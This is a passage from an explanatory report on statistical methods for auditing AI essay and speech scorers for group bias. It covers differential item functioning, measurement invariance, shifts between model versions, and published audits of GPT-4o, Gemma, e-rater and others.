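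The researchers used item response theory, which estimates students' proficiency along with each item's difficulty and how sharply the item separates strong students from weak ones. They tested whether these item properties differed between boys and girls, or between Spanish speakers and speakers of six other home languages. None of the 14 comparisons was significant after a correction for multiple testing, although the difference in difficulty for Vietnamese speakers came close (p = .0025, against a corrected threshold of .0018). The human scores showed no significant differential item functioning either.

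This is weak evidence that BERT is fair, because about 77 percent of the answers got the top score, which left little room for bias. The researchers also left out 642 recordings for which the software returned no text. Some were silent, but in others the student had whispered. If such failures are more common in one group, a system in actual use could treat that group unfairly, and this analysis would not show it.

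The larger study that followed, *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023), covered 15,000 students in grades 2–3 and 9–12. Each grade band had a short, a medium and a long speaking question, and the researchers trained a separate BERT model for each question. They compared girls with boys, and Spanish speakers with speakers of nine other first languages or language groups. To match students, they divided them into ten strata by proficiency, estimated from the listening, reading and writing questions. Leaving out the speaking questions kept any bias in the speaking scores out of the matching variable.

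The researchers calculated the matched difference for each language group in standard deviations, then averaged the absolute values. In grades 9–12, DIF by first language averaged 0.196 in the human scores, which is moderate. BERT increased it by a small but statistically significant 0.025 (95 percent confidence interval 0.011 to 0.039), to about 0.22, which is still moderate. DIF by first language in grades 2–3 and DIF by gender in both grade bands were weak, and the researchers report no significant increase from BERT in either.

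The direction of the DIF varied between groups, which the average does not show. Among the younger students, speakers of Marshallese and of Mayan languages scored lower on the speaking questions than Spanish speakers with the same proficiency in other skills. Among the older students, nearly every group scored higher than comparable Spanish speakers, so the DIF disadvantaged Spanish speakers, the reference group. Overall DIF did not differ significantly between BERT's scores and the human scores for any single language group.

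Kwako (2023) found in *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment* that longer questions had more DIF. In grades 9–12, DIF by first language in the human scores was 0.184 higher for the long question than for the short one. The long question was the only one on which BERT significantly increased DIF, by 0.032. BERT was still more accurate on that question than a second human rater, as its scores correlated .885 with the human scores, compared with .841 between two humans.

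BERT's consistency may explain part of the increase. Random errors spread out human scores, which makes an effect measured in standard deviations look smaller. If BERT and the raters measured exactly the same thing, BERT's DIF would be .885 / .841 times the human DIF, or about 5 percent larger. That would account for at least 0.01 of the 0.032 increase.

The DIF in the human scores is harder to interpret. Students who read and write equally well may still differ in how well they speak, and fair scores would then differ too. Kwako also notes that most of the other questions were easy and that easy questions may depend more on cultural knowledge, so the bias may be in the matching variable. These doubts matter less for the comparison between BERT and the raters, because the researchers matched students the same way for both. The result does not carry over to an LLM that scores from a rubric,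 because BERT learned from these raters' scores and could be expected to reproduce their patterns.

### Choosing a matching variable

A DIF analysis requires a rule for scoring the item and a variable for matching people, as Dorans and Schmitt (1991) note in *Constructed Response and Differential Item Functioning*. A test with only one essay provides nothing to match on, because people with the same total score also have the same essay score. A university that uses such a test would need an outside measure, such as school grades or another test. If teachers grade the focal group too harshly, its members will be more able than reference-group members with the same grades, and matching on grades may conceal a bias in the essay scores. Random error in the matching variable can also create false DIF when the groups differ in ability, just as error in human scores does.

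A longer test can have a similar problem if AI scores count toward the matching score. Suppose that a test has five multiple-choice questions and five AI-scored answers, each worth one point, and that the AI scorer lowers the focal group's average by 0.10 points on each answer. Focal-group members then lose 0.5 points in total. If the auditor matches on the total, they will be compared with reference-group members who are really weaker, by about 0.05 points per item. In general, if ability affects all items equally and random error is ignored,

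apparent DIF = bias in the item − average bias in the matching items

| Matching score | Apparent DIF in AI-scored answers | Apparent DIF in multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| All ten items | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Multiple-choice questions only | −0.10 | 0 |
| AI-scored answers only | 0 | +0.10 |

Matching on all ten items hides half the bias and makes the fair multiple-choice questions look biased in the focal group's favor. In simulations by Cichrová and colleagues, with samples of 10,000 and very large DIF in 5 or 10 percent of the items, 44 percent of the items without DIF still showed statistically significant differences, though all were negligible in size. One likely reason is that the items with DIF counted toward the matching total.

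Auditors can reduce the problem by removing flagged items from the matching score and rerunning the analysis. Zwick found that this improves detection when most of the DIF is in one direction but can make detection worse when the DIF is balanced between the groups. If the auditor doesn't know which pattern to expect, Zwick recommends removing the flagged items. For an audit of AI scoring, it is better to leave AI scores out of the matching variable from the start, if the test has enough other items.

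### Bias in every item

If an AI scorer marks every answer on a test and deducts the same amount from each of the focal group's answers, no item will show DIF, because the bias in each item equals the average bias in the matching items. Removing flagged items doesn't help, since none are flagged. Briggs calls this the fundamental problem of the method: if all items are biased against a group, no score from within the test can separate the bias from a real difference in ability.

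An AI scorer is more likely to cause this problem than a badly written question is, because a scorer that penalizes a dialect will probably do so on every question where students write more than a few words, whereas question writers' mistakes vary from question to question.

If a bias affects every item, comparing human and AI results will reveal it only if the auditor uses the same matching variable for both. If the auditor matches on the total AI score when analyzing AI scores and on the total human score when analyzing human scores, neither analysis will show DIF, even if the raters are fair and the AI scorer is not. Matching on the total human score in both analyses would reveal the bias, and so would the structural equation test, which does not depend on other items. If the raters have the same bias, the auditor needs evidence from outside the test.

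### What a flag means

DIF is a reason to examine an item, not proof that it is unfair. ETS gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and few on geometry. Matching people on total score mostly matches them on algebra. If one group knows more geometry than another group with the same algebra skills, the geometry questions will show DIF even though nothing is wrong with them. The same could happen on a history test with 40 multiple-choice questions and one AI-scored essay. If one group writes better than another group that knows the same facts, the essay could show DIF even if the AI scores it fairly.

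Some flags are also due to chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organization ACT, warns that when only about 5 percent of a test's items are flagged, a sizable share of those flags may be false. An auditor who tests 40 items for each of six focal groups runs 240 tests, and about 12 will be significant at the 5 percent level even if no item has DIF. Stricter limits reduce false flags but leave more items with DIF undetected.

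## Testing measurement invariance across groups and model versions

Many AI scorers rate several traits of an essay, such as ideas, organization and language, and add the ratings into a total. An auditor could test each trait score for DIF separately, but a factor model tests them together and shows how much a biased trait score changes the total. The model has the same form as the structural equation test, but it relates several trait scores to one construct, in this case writing ability:

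trait score = intercept + loading × construct + error

Each trait has its own intercept, loading and error variance. The auditor usually scales ability so that the reference group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The intercept is then the expected score of a writer whose ability equals the reference group's average, and the loading is the number of points the expected score rises for each standard deviation of ability. The error includes random scoring mistakes and anything that affects only one trait, such as a talent for spelling.

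Measurement invariance means that scores relate to the construct in the same way in every group. The auditor tests it by fitting the model to both groups at once, using the averages, variances and correlations of the trait scores. The auditor can run the test without human ratings, but it then only compares the AI's trait scores with one another.

### The four levels of invariance

The auditor adds equality constraints one type at a time, in the same sequence researchers use for questionnaires. *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, a study of job strain, explains which comparisons the first three levels of invariance permit.

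Configural invariance requires the same traits to reflect the same construct in every group, though the loadings and intercepts may differ. It would fail if language scores reflected writing ability among students who type, but mostly the quality of the speech-recognition software among students who dictate. Total scores would then measure different things in the two groups and couldn't be meaningfully compared. Three trait scores are too few to test configural invariance, because a one-construct model fits almost any three scores perfectly. The auditor needs a fourth trait or a second essay from each student.

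Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. If the language loading is 0.8 for native speakers and 0.4 for second-language writers, the same difference in ability produces half as large a difference in points among second-language writers. Equal loadings let the auditor compare relationships across groups, such as how strongly writing ability is related to years of English classes. They do not justify comparing group averages, since the scorer might still take the same number of points off every focal-group essay.

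Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts across groups, so that writers of equal ability get the same average score on each trait. An AI scorer that penalizes unfamiliar idioms would probably fail this test, because second-language writers would have a lower intercept on the language trait. An auditor needs scalar invariance before treating a gap in average scores as a gap in ability.

Strict invariance adds equal error variances, so scores are equally precise in every group. If scores are less precise for second-language writers, more of the good writers in that group will fall below a cutoff by chance, and more of the weak ones will land above it, even when the group's average is right. When errors are normally distributed, strict invariance amounts to separation with writing ability in place of the essay's true score. Even strictly invariant scores may predict later grades differently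 in different groups.

### A lower intercept on one trait

Suppose an AI scorer rates essays on three traits, each from 1 to 6. Every loading is 0.8 and every error variance is 0.36, which gives each trait score a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The focal group's average ability is half a standard deviation lower than the reference group's, perhaps because of worse schooling. The scorer takes 0.3 points off the language score of every focal-group essay.

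| Trait | Reference average | Focal average | Gap due to ability | Gap due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Organization | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Language | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 10.5 | 9.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Bias accounts for a fifth of the gap in total scores. If students need a total of 12 to enter an advanced class, and totals are normally distributed, about 13 percent of the focal group will qualify. Without the bias, about 15 percent would, so the lower language intercept excludes about one in six of the focal-group students who should get in.

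An auditor who assumes equal intercepts will also overestimate the difference in ability between the groups. The average gap per trait is 0.5 points, which the model would convert to 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63 standard deviations of ability, while the real difference is 0.5 standard deviations.

### Deciding whether scores are invariant

At each level, the auditor checks how much worse the model fits after adding the new equalities, usually by testing the rise in chi-square, a measure of misfit. In the example, with 500 essays per group, requiring equal intercepts would raise chi-square by a little over 40 with two degrees of freedom, whereas chance alone would raise it by about 2.

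With 5,000 essays per group, the chi-square test would usually detect a gap as small as 0.05 points in the language intercept, so researchers also use fit indices. The table gives Hu and Bentler's cutoffs for good fit, as reported in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices* (Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner, 2023). It also gives common limits on how much the indices can change from one level of invariance to the next.

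| Index | What it measures | Good fit | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | Improvement over a model in which the traits are unrelated | .95 or more | Fall of .01 |
| RMSEA | Misfit per degree of freedom | .06 or less | Rise of .015 |
| SRMR | Typical gap between observed and predicted correlations | .08 or less | Rise of .030 (metric); .010 or .015 (scalar) |

SRMR has two limits for scalar invariance because *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* uses .010 and *Determinants of higher education teachers’ intention to use technology-based exams* uses .015.

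Chi-square and the fit indices can also lead to opposite conclusions. *A multigroup structural equation modeling analysis of students' perception, motivation, and performance* compared male and female students. Requiring equal intercepts raised chi-square by 70 with 15 degrees of freedom, a highly significant increase. But the CFI fell by exactly .01, and the paper accepted scalar invariance.

Groskurth and colleagues object to any fixed cutoff. Hu and Bentler derived theirs from simulated tests with three constructs and five scores for each, which hardly resemble an essay scorer that rates three traits. The fit indices also depend on sample size, the number of scores and the size of the loadings, as well as on faults in the model. Groskurth and colleagues recommend tailored cutoffs, which the auditor can set by simulating data that resemble the actual scores and checking how the indices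 behave.

In the example, the biased language intercept would lower the CFI by about .03, so the scorer would fail. But a gap of up to about 0.16 points would pass, even though it could affect students near a cutoff. Some researchers use a stricter CFI limit of .002. In simulations reported in *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models*, a sample of 400 people was enough to detect only large violations with that limit, while 800 gave adequate power.

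When the loadings are equal, a focal group that is 0.7 points behind on language and 0.4 behind on the other traits has a language intercept 0.3 points lower. With 500 essays per group, the margin of error is about 0.09 points.

### Partial invariance

If only the language intercept differs, the auditor can let it vary between groups and keep the others equal. Psychometricians call this partial invariance. The model then estimates the difference in ability from ideas and organization alone, which gives the correct value of 0.4 / 0.8, or half a standard deviation. This corrects the auditor's comparison of the groups, but the totals students receive are still biased.

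Partial invariance also depends on knowing which scores are unbiased. A model in which the language scores are fair and the AI scorer gives the focal group 0.3 points too many on both ideas and organization would fit the same data equally well. The real difference in ability would then be 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88 standard deviations. It is a reasonable first guess that the bias is in the one trait that differs from the other two, but the trait scores cannot confirm it.

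The lower language intercept may reflect a real difference in skill rather than bias. Second-language writers may have weaker grammar than native speakers whose ideas and organization are equally good, and a fair scorer would give them lower language scores. If human language scores show no such gap, the AI scorer is the likely cause.

### Where bias can enter a machine-learning scorer

A lower intercept does not show how the difference arose. In *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, Tay, Woo and colleagues (2022) connect measurement invariance with the steps of building a scorer. They define machine-learning measurement bias as a trained model functioning differently between groups. One sign of bias is that members of different groups get different predicted scores despite having the same "ground truth", and another is that predictions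 are less accurate for one group. Ground truth is the score the developer trained the model to predict, which for an essay scorer is usually a human rating. Even without bias, random error in the ratings can produce the first sign, and a narrower spread of scores in one group can produce the second.

Tay and colleagues list six possible sources of bias. Most of their examples concern personality assessment, so the table applies the list to student work.

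| Stage | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Ground truth | Raters mark down a dialect, or the training essays include few from the focal group |
| Data | Platform-based construct | A timed, typed essay reflects ordinary writing ability less well in one group |
| Data | Behavioral expression | Equally able writers from different groups choose different words |
| Data | Feature computing | Speech-recognition software makes more mistakes with one accent |
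| Training | Feature use | The developer scores one group on vocabulary and another on sentence length |
| Training | Feature weighting and transformation | Vocabulary counts for more in one group, or the developer standardizes it separately by group |

A bias at one step carries over to later ones. If speech-recognition software mistranscribes accented speech, the vocabulary features computed from the transcript will be wrong, and so will the score. Tay and colleagues therefore recommend checking the steps in order.

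The last two sources are more controversial. Tay and colleagues consider a scorer biased if it uses different features or weights for different groups, even when its predictions are equally accurate, because it doesn't measure the groups in the same way. They acknowledge the opposing argument that separate formulas can compensate for biased data. Separate formulas may also be illegal in selection. Tay and colleagues think the US Civil Rights Act of 1991, in its provisions on employment, probably bans standardizing features within racial groups or by sex.

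Using one LLM prompt for everyone avoids deliberate differences of this kind, but a flexible model may still, in effect, give grammar more weight in essays that look like second-language writing. The language score would then have a different loading or intercept for second-language writers.

### Model versions as groups

The factor model can also test whether an AI scorer still works as it did before an update. The auditor has the old and new versions score the same essays, then treats the versions as groups. Researchers use the four levels of invariance similarly when they test the same people repeatedly, as in *Executive Function and Language Expression in Preschool Children*. The model must let the errors for each trait correlate across versions, because an essay with unusually good spelling will probably get a high language score from both.

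Comparing model versions on the same essays holds the writers' ability constant, which comparing groups of students does not. Any change in the average score therefore comes from the scorer, so the auditor can detect an update that lowers every trait score by the same amount.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs score 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam. The essays are scored on five traits, for a maximum total of 1,000 points. The LLMs included five pairs of older and newer models.

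| Change of model | Shift in average total | Correlation with human scores, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | .51, .51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | .51, .53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | .55, .56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .47, .50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | .50, .53 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and the largest was 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, yet the correlations hardly changed. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much more severe in the next, so earlier updates are a poor guide to later ones. Sunkavalli also lost access to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 during the study, so auditors should save the old version's scores while they still can.

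Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect the four larger shifts, while the smallest required about 100. On average, calibrating each version against 100 human-scored essays removed almost all of the 133-point shift. But applying the same correction to everyone cannot remove a shift that differs between groups. If an update lowers the reference group's scores by 120 points and the focal group's by 160, adding 120 points to every score leaves the focal group's scores 40 points lower than before the update.

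The essays came without demographic information, so Sunkavalli could not test for such differences. Doing so takes more essays than detecting an overall shift. In the study, the change in an essay's score from one version to the next had a standard deviation of between 47 and 104 points, depending on the models. With a value of 75 and n essays in each group, the margin of error for the difference between the groups' shifts is

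margin = 1.96 × 75 × √(2/n)

The smallest detectable difference is about 46 points with 20 essays per group and 21 points with 100. The latter is a little over 0.1 standard deviations of the human scores.

### Changes of prompt and rubric

A new prompt may change scores on some traits more than others. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* tested Llama 3.1 70B on about 6,500 essays by English learners, which human raters had scored from 1 to 5 on six traits. One prompt gave the model only the trait names, and the other gave it the full rubric. The table shows the average AI score minus the average human score.

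| Trait | Names only | Full rubric | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −0.12 | −0.55 | −0.43 |
| Phraseology | −0.74 | −1.07 | −0.33 |
| Syntax | −0.48 | −0.73 | −0.25 |
| Vocabulary | −0.55 | −0.67 | −0.12 |
| Conventions | −1.05 | −1.03 | +0.02 |
| Grammar | −1.04 | −0.95 | +0.09 |

The two prompts would fail a test of scalar invariance, because the full rubric lowered cohesion scores by 0.43 points but raised grammar scores slightly. The standard deviation of the grammar scores also fell from 0.54 to 0.37, so the loadings may have changed too. On a different set of essays, each given a single overall score, the full rubric shrank the gap between AI and human averages from −0.39 to −0.05. A prompt that suits holistic scoring may therefore be a bad choice for trait scoring.

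Sunkavalli also found that, on the same Brazilian essays, switching between a rubric with one overall score and one with five trait scores changed a model's severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations, and the direction depended on the model. Rewording the rubric changed the models' severity ranking only slightly in Portuguese (a rank correlation of .89), but more in English (.56). An audit's results therefore apply only to the combination of model, prompt and rubric that the auditor tested.

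### Trait scores that nearly duplicate each other

Tests of invariance across groups are informative only if the trait scores contain separate information. Suppose all three of an LLM's trait scores follow its overall judgment of the essay, and that judgment is 0.3 points too low for the focal group. Every trait score falls by 0.3 and the total by 0.9, three times the bias in the earlier example. The scores can still pass all four levels because the factor model treats the drop as lower ability in the focal group. With loadings of 0.8, it underestimates that group's ability by 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. DIF analysis has the same weakness when a bias affects every item.

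Human raters' scores for a single trait can rank essays almost exactly as their overall scores do. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) combined the ratings of 12 raters on 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English. The combined scores for logic had a rank correlation of .98 with those for overall quality. GPT-4.1's scores for logic correlated .81 with the human scores for logic, but its overall scores correlated .92 with those same human scores. So a high correlation with human trait scores is poor evidence that an LLM can tell the traits apart.

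Bannò and colleagues propose a stricter check. They standardize the trait scores, subtract each essay's own average, and test whether the essay's relative strengths and weaknesses are the same in the AI and human scores. On a 100-point measure of accuracy in identifying weaknesses, GPT-4.1 scored 34 and a single human rater scored 31, while guessing would score about 12. The trait scores therefore contain only a little information specific to each trait. An auditor could run this check in each group before relying on an invariance test.

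Experiments on the internal activity of language models also suggest that traits are hard to separate. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) studied 25 models as they scored English essays and short answers by Taiwanese college students. The researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with traits such as grammar and vocabulary, then strengthened one pattern at a time while the models scored responses with a known weakness. Strengthening the pattern for the weak trait raised the overall score by only about 2 percent more than strengthening the pattern for another trait. This evidence is indirect because the researchers measured the effect on overall scores. The models were also small and had not been trained to follow instructions.

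Asking for each trait score in a separate request may help. In Sunkavalli's test of six cheaper models, this reduced the median correlation among trait scores, after controlling for overall quality, from .31 to .16. But a model can still mark down the same dialect in every request.

To detect a bias that all the AI's trait scores share, the auditor has to add scores from another source, such as human ratings or a multiple-choice test. Suppose the auditor includes two fair human trait scores alongside the three AI scores that are each 0.3 points too low. The five scores will no longer pass as scalar invariant, but the auditor must still decide which to trust. A program that frees as few intercepts as possible will free the two human ones and treat the three biased AI scores as correct. The auditor should therefore choose the trusted scores in advance, based on outside evidence that they are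 fair.

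## What audits of automated essay scoring have found

Most published audits of essay scorers are simpler than the tests described so far. They compare average AI and human scores for each group, or match essays on a single human score, and few allow for error in the human ratings. Both methods can create false gaps between groups. A comparison of averages will make a scorer that pulls scores toward the overall average seem to mark down groups of strong writers. If essays are matched on an imperfect human score instead, a scorer will seem to favor those groups.

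### Scorers trained on human scores

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012), an early audit of e-rater by ETS researchers, looked for differences by gender, ethnicity and country. According to The Hechinger Report, e-rater tended to give TOEFL essays from China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Korea higher scores than human raters did. As mentioned earlier, speakers of Arabic and Hindi got relatively lower scores from the machine. One possible explanation for the high scores is that some Asian test takers had memorized well-structured paragraphs. Human raters easily noticed that these were off topic, while e-rater may have given credit for the structure.

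The 2012 audit compared averages, so compression may have distorted some of the gaps, but it probably cannot explain all of them. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, by John Maurice Gayed of Waseda University, gives the human ratings for a large collection of TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007. Raters put 58 percent of Hindi speakers' essays in the top band, but only 18 percent of Arabic speakers'. If those figures are typical, compression would have lowered the Hindi speakers' scores and raised the Arabic speakers', but in the audit both groups did relatively worse with machine scoring than with human raters.

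Ramineni and Williamson (2018) investigated similar gaps on the GRE in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*. They concluded that human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, a rater might refuse to give a high score to any essay that ignores the question, however fluent it is. A gap between human and machine scores can therefore reflect how either the raters or e-rater score essays.

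*A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage* (Litman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared feature-based scorers, neural networks and hybrids of the two on the same essays, which were scored on how well upper elementary students used evidence from a text. The types of scorer showed different biases, involving gender, race and socioeconomic status. These differences must come from the scorers, since the students and essays were the same.

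Training data can matter as much as the type of scorer. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two studies of this. In the first, which compared nine scoring methods, scorers trained on one topic showed more bias by economic status than scorers trained across topics. In the second, researchers trained scorers on German secondary school essays written only by students with high or low cognitive ability. The scorers showed no bias but were much less accurate for students unlike those in the training set.

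Some audits find almost no bias. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) applies the three measures of Loukina and colleagues to automated scorers for a French certification exam and reports no bias by gender, task or language of use. Small biases by task and language of use appeared only among essays whose raters agreed weakly. In that sample, language of use explained up to 20 percent of the variation in one model's squared errors. Human scores are least trustworthy for these essays, so the difference may come from the raters.

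### GPT-4o and Asian American writers

Johnson and Zhang (2024), in *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, tested GPT-4o, an LLM that had no training on the human raters' scores. It scored 13,121 argumentative essays from PERSUADE, a public collection, all written by American students in grades 8 to 12 between 2015 and 2019. GPT-4o got the same six-point scoring guide as the raters but no sample essays, and neither the model nor the raters had any information about the students' race.

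In a draft of the study described by The Hechinger Report, GPT-4o scored essays much lower than the human raters did, averaging 2.8 against their 3.7. Asian American students averaged 4.3 from the raters and 3.2 from GPT-4o, a drop of 1.1 points, while white, Black and Hispanic students lost about 0.9. Johnson and Zhang could not explain the extra penalty for Asian American students, which they considered not terribly large but too substantial to ignore.

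Compression alone could produce these averages. The raters gave a 6 to 732 essays and GPT-4o gave a 6 to only three, so it clearly compressed the top of the scale. Suppose its scores rose by two thirds of a point for each point of true score. Asian American students were 0.6 points above the overall average, so they would lose 0.2 points more than the average student even if GPT-4o scored their essays the same as equally good essays by other students. Johnson and Zhang also calculated differences adjusted for random error in the human ratings. Such an adjustment removes the effect of compression only if it compares essays with the same true score.

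If compression is the explanation, however, the other groups' equal losses are suspicious. Black and Hispanic students average below white students on many American writing tests. If their average here was half a point lower, compression should have made their loss about 0.17 points smaller than white students' loss. An equal loss would then mean that GPT-4o scored them lower than white students whose essays were equally good. The averages cannot show whether GPT-4o was unfair to Asian American students, to Black and Hispanic students, or to neither.

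The public version of PERSUADE makes this hard to resolve because it includes only one of the two human scores given to each essay. Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*, therefore did no true-score evaluation when they tested other scorers on PERSUADE essays. Asian and Pacific Islander students wrote at most 6 percent of the essays, or about 130, on any of the study's seven questions.

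### GPT-4o with sample essays

In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion about the same model, finding its bias minimal. They used about 5,200 unpublished essays from ASAP 2.0, a collection that shares at least one assignment with PERSUADE. Their prompt gave GPT-4o a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays at each score.

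Much of the analysis compares GPT-4o's average scores between groups, which tests independence, not bias. Asian and Pacific Islander students scored 0.71 standard deviations above Black students. Gaps by economic disadvantage (0.38), English-learner status (0.34) and gender (0.08) were smaller. The human scores showed similar patterns, so these gaps may reflect real differences in the essays, bias that GPT-4o shares with the human raters, or both.

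The researchers also compared GPT-4o's average score with the raters' average in each group. The difference was statistically significant in every group except Asian and Pacific Islander students and American Indian and Alaska Native students, but the researchers classed all the differences as small or negligible. Their standard was lenient, since they required an effect of at least 0.5 standard deviations for practical significance, five times the usual limit for the standardized mean difference (SMD). A scorer could lower every essay score in one group by 0.3 standard deviations and still have "minimal" bias by this standard.

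Asian students had the largest gap between GPT-4o and the raters in one study and no significant gap in the other. The sample essays in the prompt may have made the difference, but the two studies also used different essays and different statistics. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run both prompts on the same essays. GPT-4o's scores were still compressed when the prompt included sample essays. It gave no essay a 6, although the human raters gave some.

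### Writers who are still learning English

Yang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's scoring errors are related to its ability to guess a writer's demographics. They used 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six topics, including 561 by non-native speakers of English. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native speaker, and scored the essay using three sample essays.

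GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender for only 8 percent of the essays and was right in about 92 percent of those cases. It guessed the language background of nearly every writer, with an average accuracy of 82 percent. But 90 percent of the writers were native speakers, and on five of the six topics, answering "native" every time would have been more accurate.

GPT-4o's average absolute scoring error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native writers when it had guessed their language background correctly, but the difference was close to zero when it had not. Gender differences were mostly insignificant.

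This does not show that recognizing non-native writers makes GPT-4o score them differently, because the essays it recognized probably had the most errors or unusual phrasing, which could affect the score directly. Topic could also affect the comparison, because two thirds of the non-native writers, but only 22 percent of the native ones, wrote about distance learning. Among correctly classified essays, the paper's regression coefficients imply that scoring errors differed by 0.42 points between non-native and native writers overall. The difference within each topic was smaller, ranging from −0.21 to +0.37. Yang and colleagues do not specify whether a positive error means a score that is too high or too low.

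Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, studied much younger writers. Third and fourth graders in one American school district wrote the 541 informative essays, about national parks or crabs, in 2018. About 40 percent of the students were English learners. Human raters scored each essay on six traits from 1 to 5, for a total between 6 and 30. The researchers compared three LLMs with the current version of PEG, which descends from Page's program and combines more than 800 features with deep learning.

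The LLMs did best with a prompt that described the students' grade level and included five scored essays. Claude Sonnet 4's quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) rose from .30 with the basic prompt to .69 with this one. The table shows agreement with the first human rater on the total score, with the LLMs using this prompt.

| Scorer | All students | English learners | Other students |
|---|---|---|---|
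| PEG | .76 | .69 | .80 |
| GPT-4o | .72 | .67 | .74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .69 | .61 | .71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .60 | .54 | .63 |

Every scorer agreed less with the rater on English learners' essays. The lower agreement could reflect a narrower range of quality among those essays, but the researchers also compared the size of the errors. PEG's average error was 0.69 points larger for English learners, a significant difference, while the LLMs showed no significant difference.

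The pattern reversed after the researchers controlled for the human score. English-learner status then explained a small but significant share of the variation in the LLMs' errors, between 0.9 and 1.6 percent, but no significant share of the variation in PEG's. A ranking of the scorers by fairness would therefore depend on which statistic the auditor chose.

Huang and Wilson used absolute errors, so none of these figures shows whether a group's scores were too high or too low. If a scorer gave every English learner 2 points too few and everyone else 2 points too many, its errors would be equally large in both groups and the test would find no difference. The human benchmark is also weak because, although two raters agreed very closely (a QWK of .91), the second rater scored only 57 essays, perhaps two dozen of them by English learners.

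### TOEFL essays by speakers of eleven languages

Gayed's audit, published in July 2026, is much larger. It tested Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and repeat the test. Gayed had fine-tuned the model on 480 TOEFL essays about two questions. In the audit, it scored 12,100 other TOEFL essays about eight new questions, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages.

At least two ETS raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5, and their scores were normally averaged to the nearest half point. The public data contain only three bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5). Gemma gave scores in half points, which Gayed converted to the same bands.

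Gemma did acceptably by the usual measures. It put 78 percent of the essays in the right band, with a QWK of .70, and was wrong by two bands on only two essays, which it rated high and the raters rated low. Both texts break off mid-sentence, so the raters may have seen different text from what Gemma scored. QWK varied little across the eight questions, from .68 to .73.

The differences by first language were larger. Gayed compared the half-point scores that Gemma gave to essays that human raters had placed in the same band. Speakers of four European languages (German, French, Spanish and Italian) scored above speakers of three East Asian languages (Chinese, Japanese and Korean) in every band. The difference was largest among medium essays, at 0.33 points, compared with 0.30 among high essays and 0.21 among low ones. The 11 languages ranked in nearly the same order in every band.

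These gaps changed many essays' bands. Of the essays that raters put in the high band, Gemma moved 48 percent of those by Japanese speakers down to medium, compared with 14 percent of those by German speakers. Of the essays that raters put in the low band, it moved 51 percent of those by European-language writers up to medium, compared with 34 percent of those by East Asian-language writers. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to who benefits. In the low band, Gemma was more accurate for East Asian-language writers because it overscored fewer of them.

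The mix of languages in the 480 training essays does not explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote nearly the same number (56 and 52), yet Gemma scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Chinese speakers wrote the most, 83, and Gemma also scored them below average.

### Why three bands cannot settle the question

Essays in the same band vary in quality. The medium band includes essays that raters scored 2.5 and others they scored 3.5. If German speakers' medium essays were mostly 3.5s and Japanese speakers' mostly 2.5s, a fair scorer would give the German speakers higher scores within the band. Gayed acknowledges that the data cannot separate this explanation from bias.

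There is some reason to take it seriously. The table compares each group's human ratings with Gemma's offset, which is how many standard deviations Gemma's scores for the group were from the average for essays in the same human rating band.

| First language | Essays that raters put in the high band | Gemma's offset |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
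| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

The two columns correlate at .94. Groups whose essays the raters scored higher also got higher scores from Gemma within each band, whether or not their languages were European. Hindi speakers had one of the highest offsets, and Italian speakers were about average. This is what we would expect if stronger groups' essays tend to be near the top of each band.

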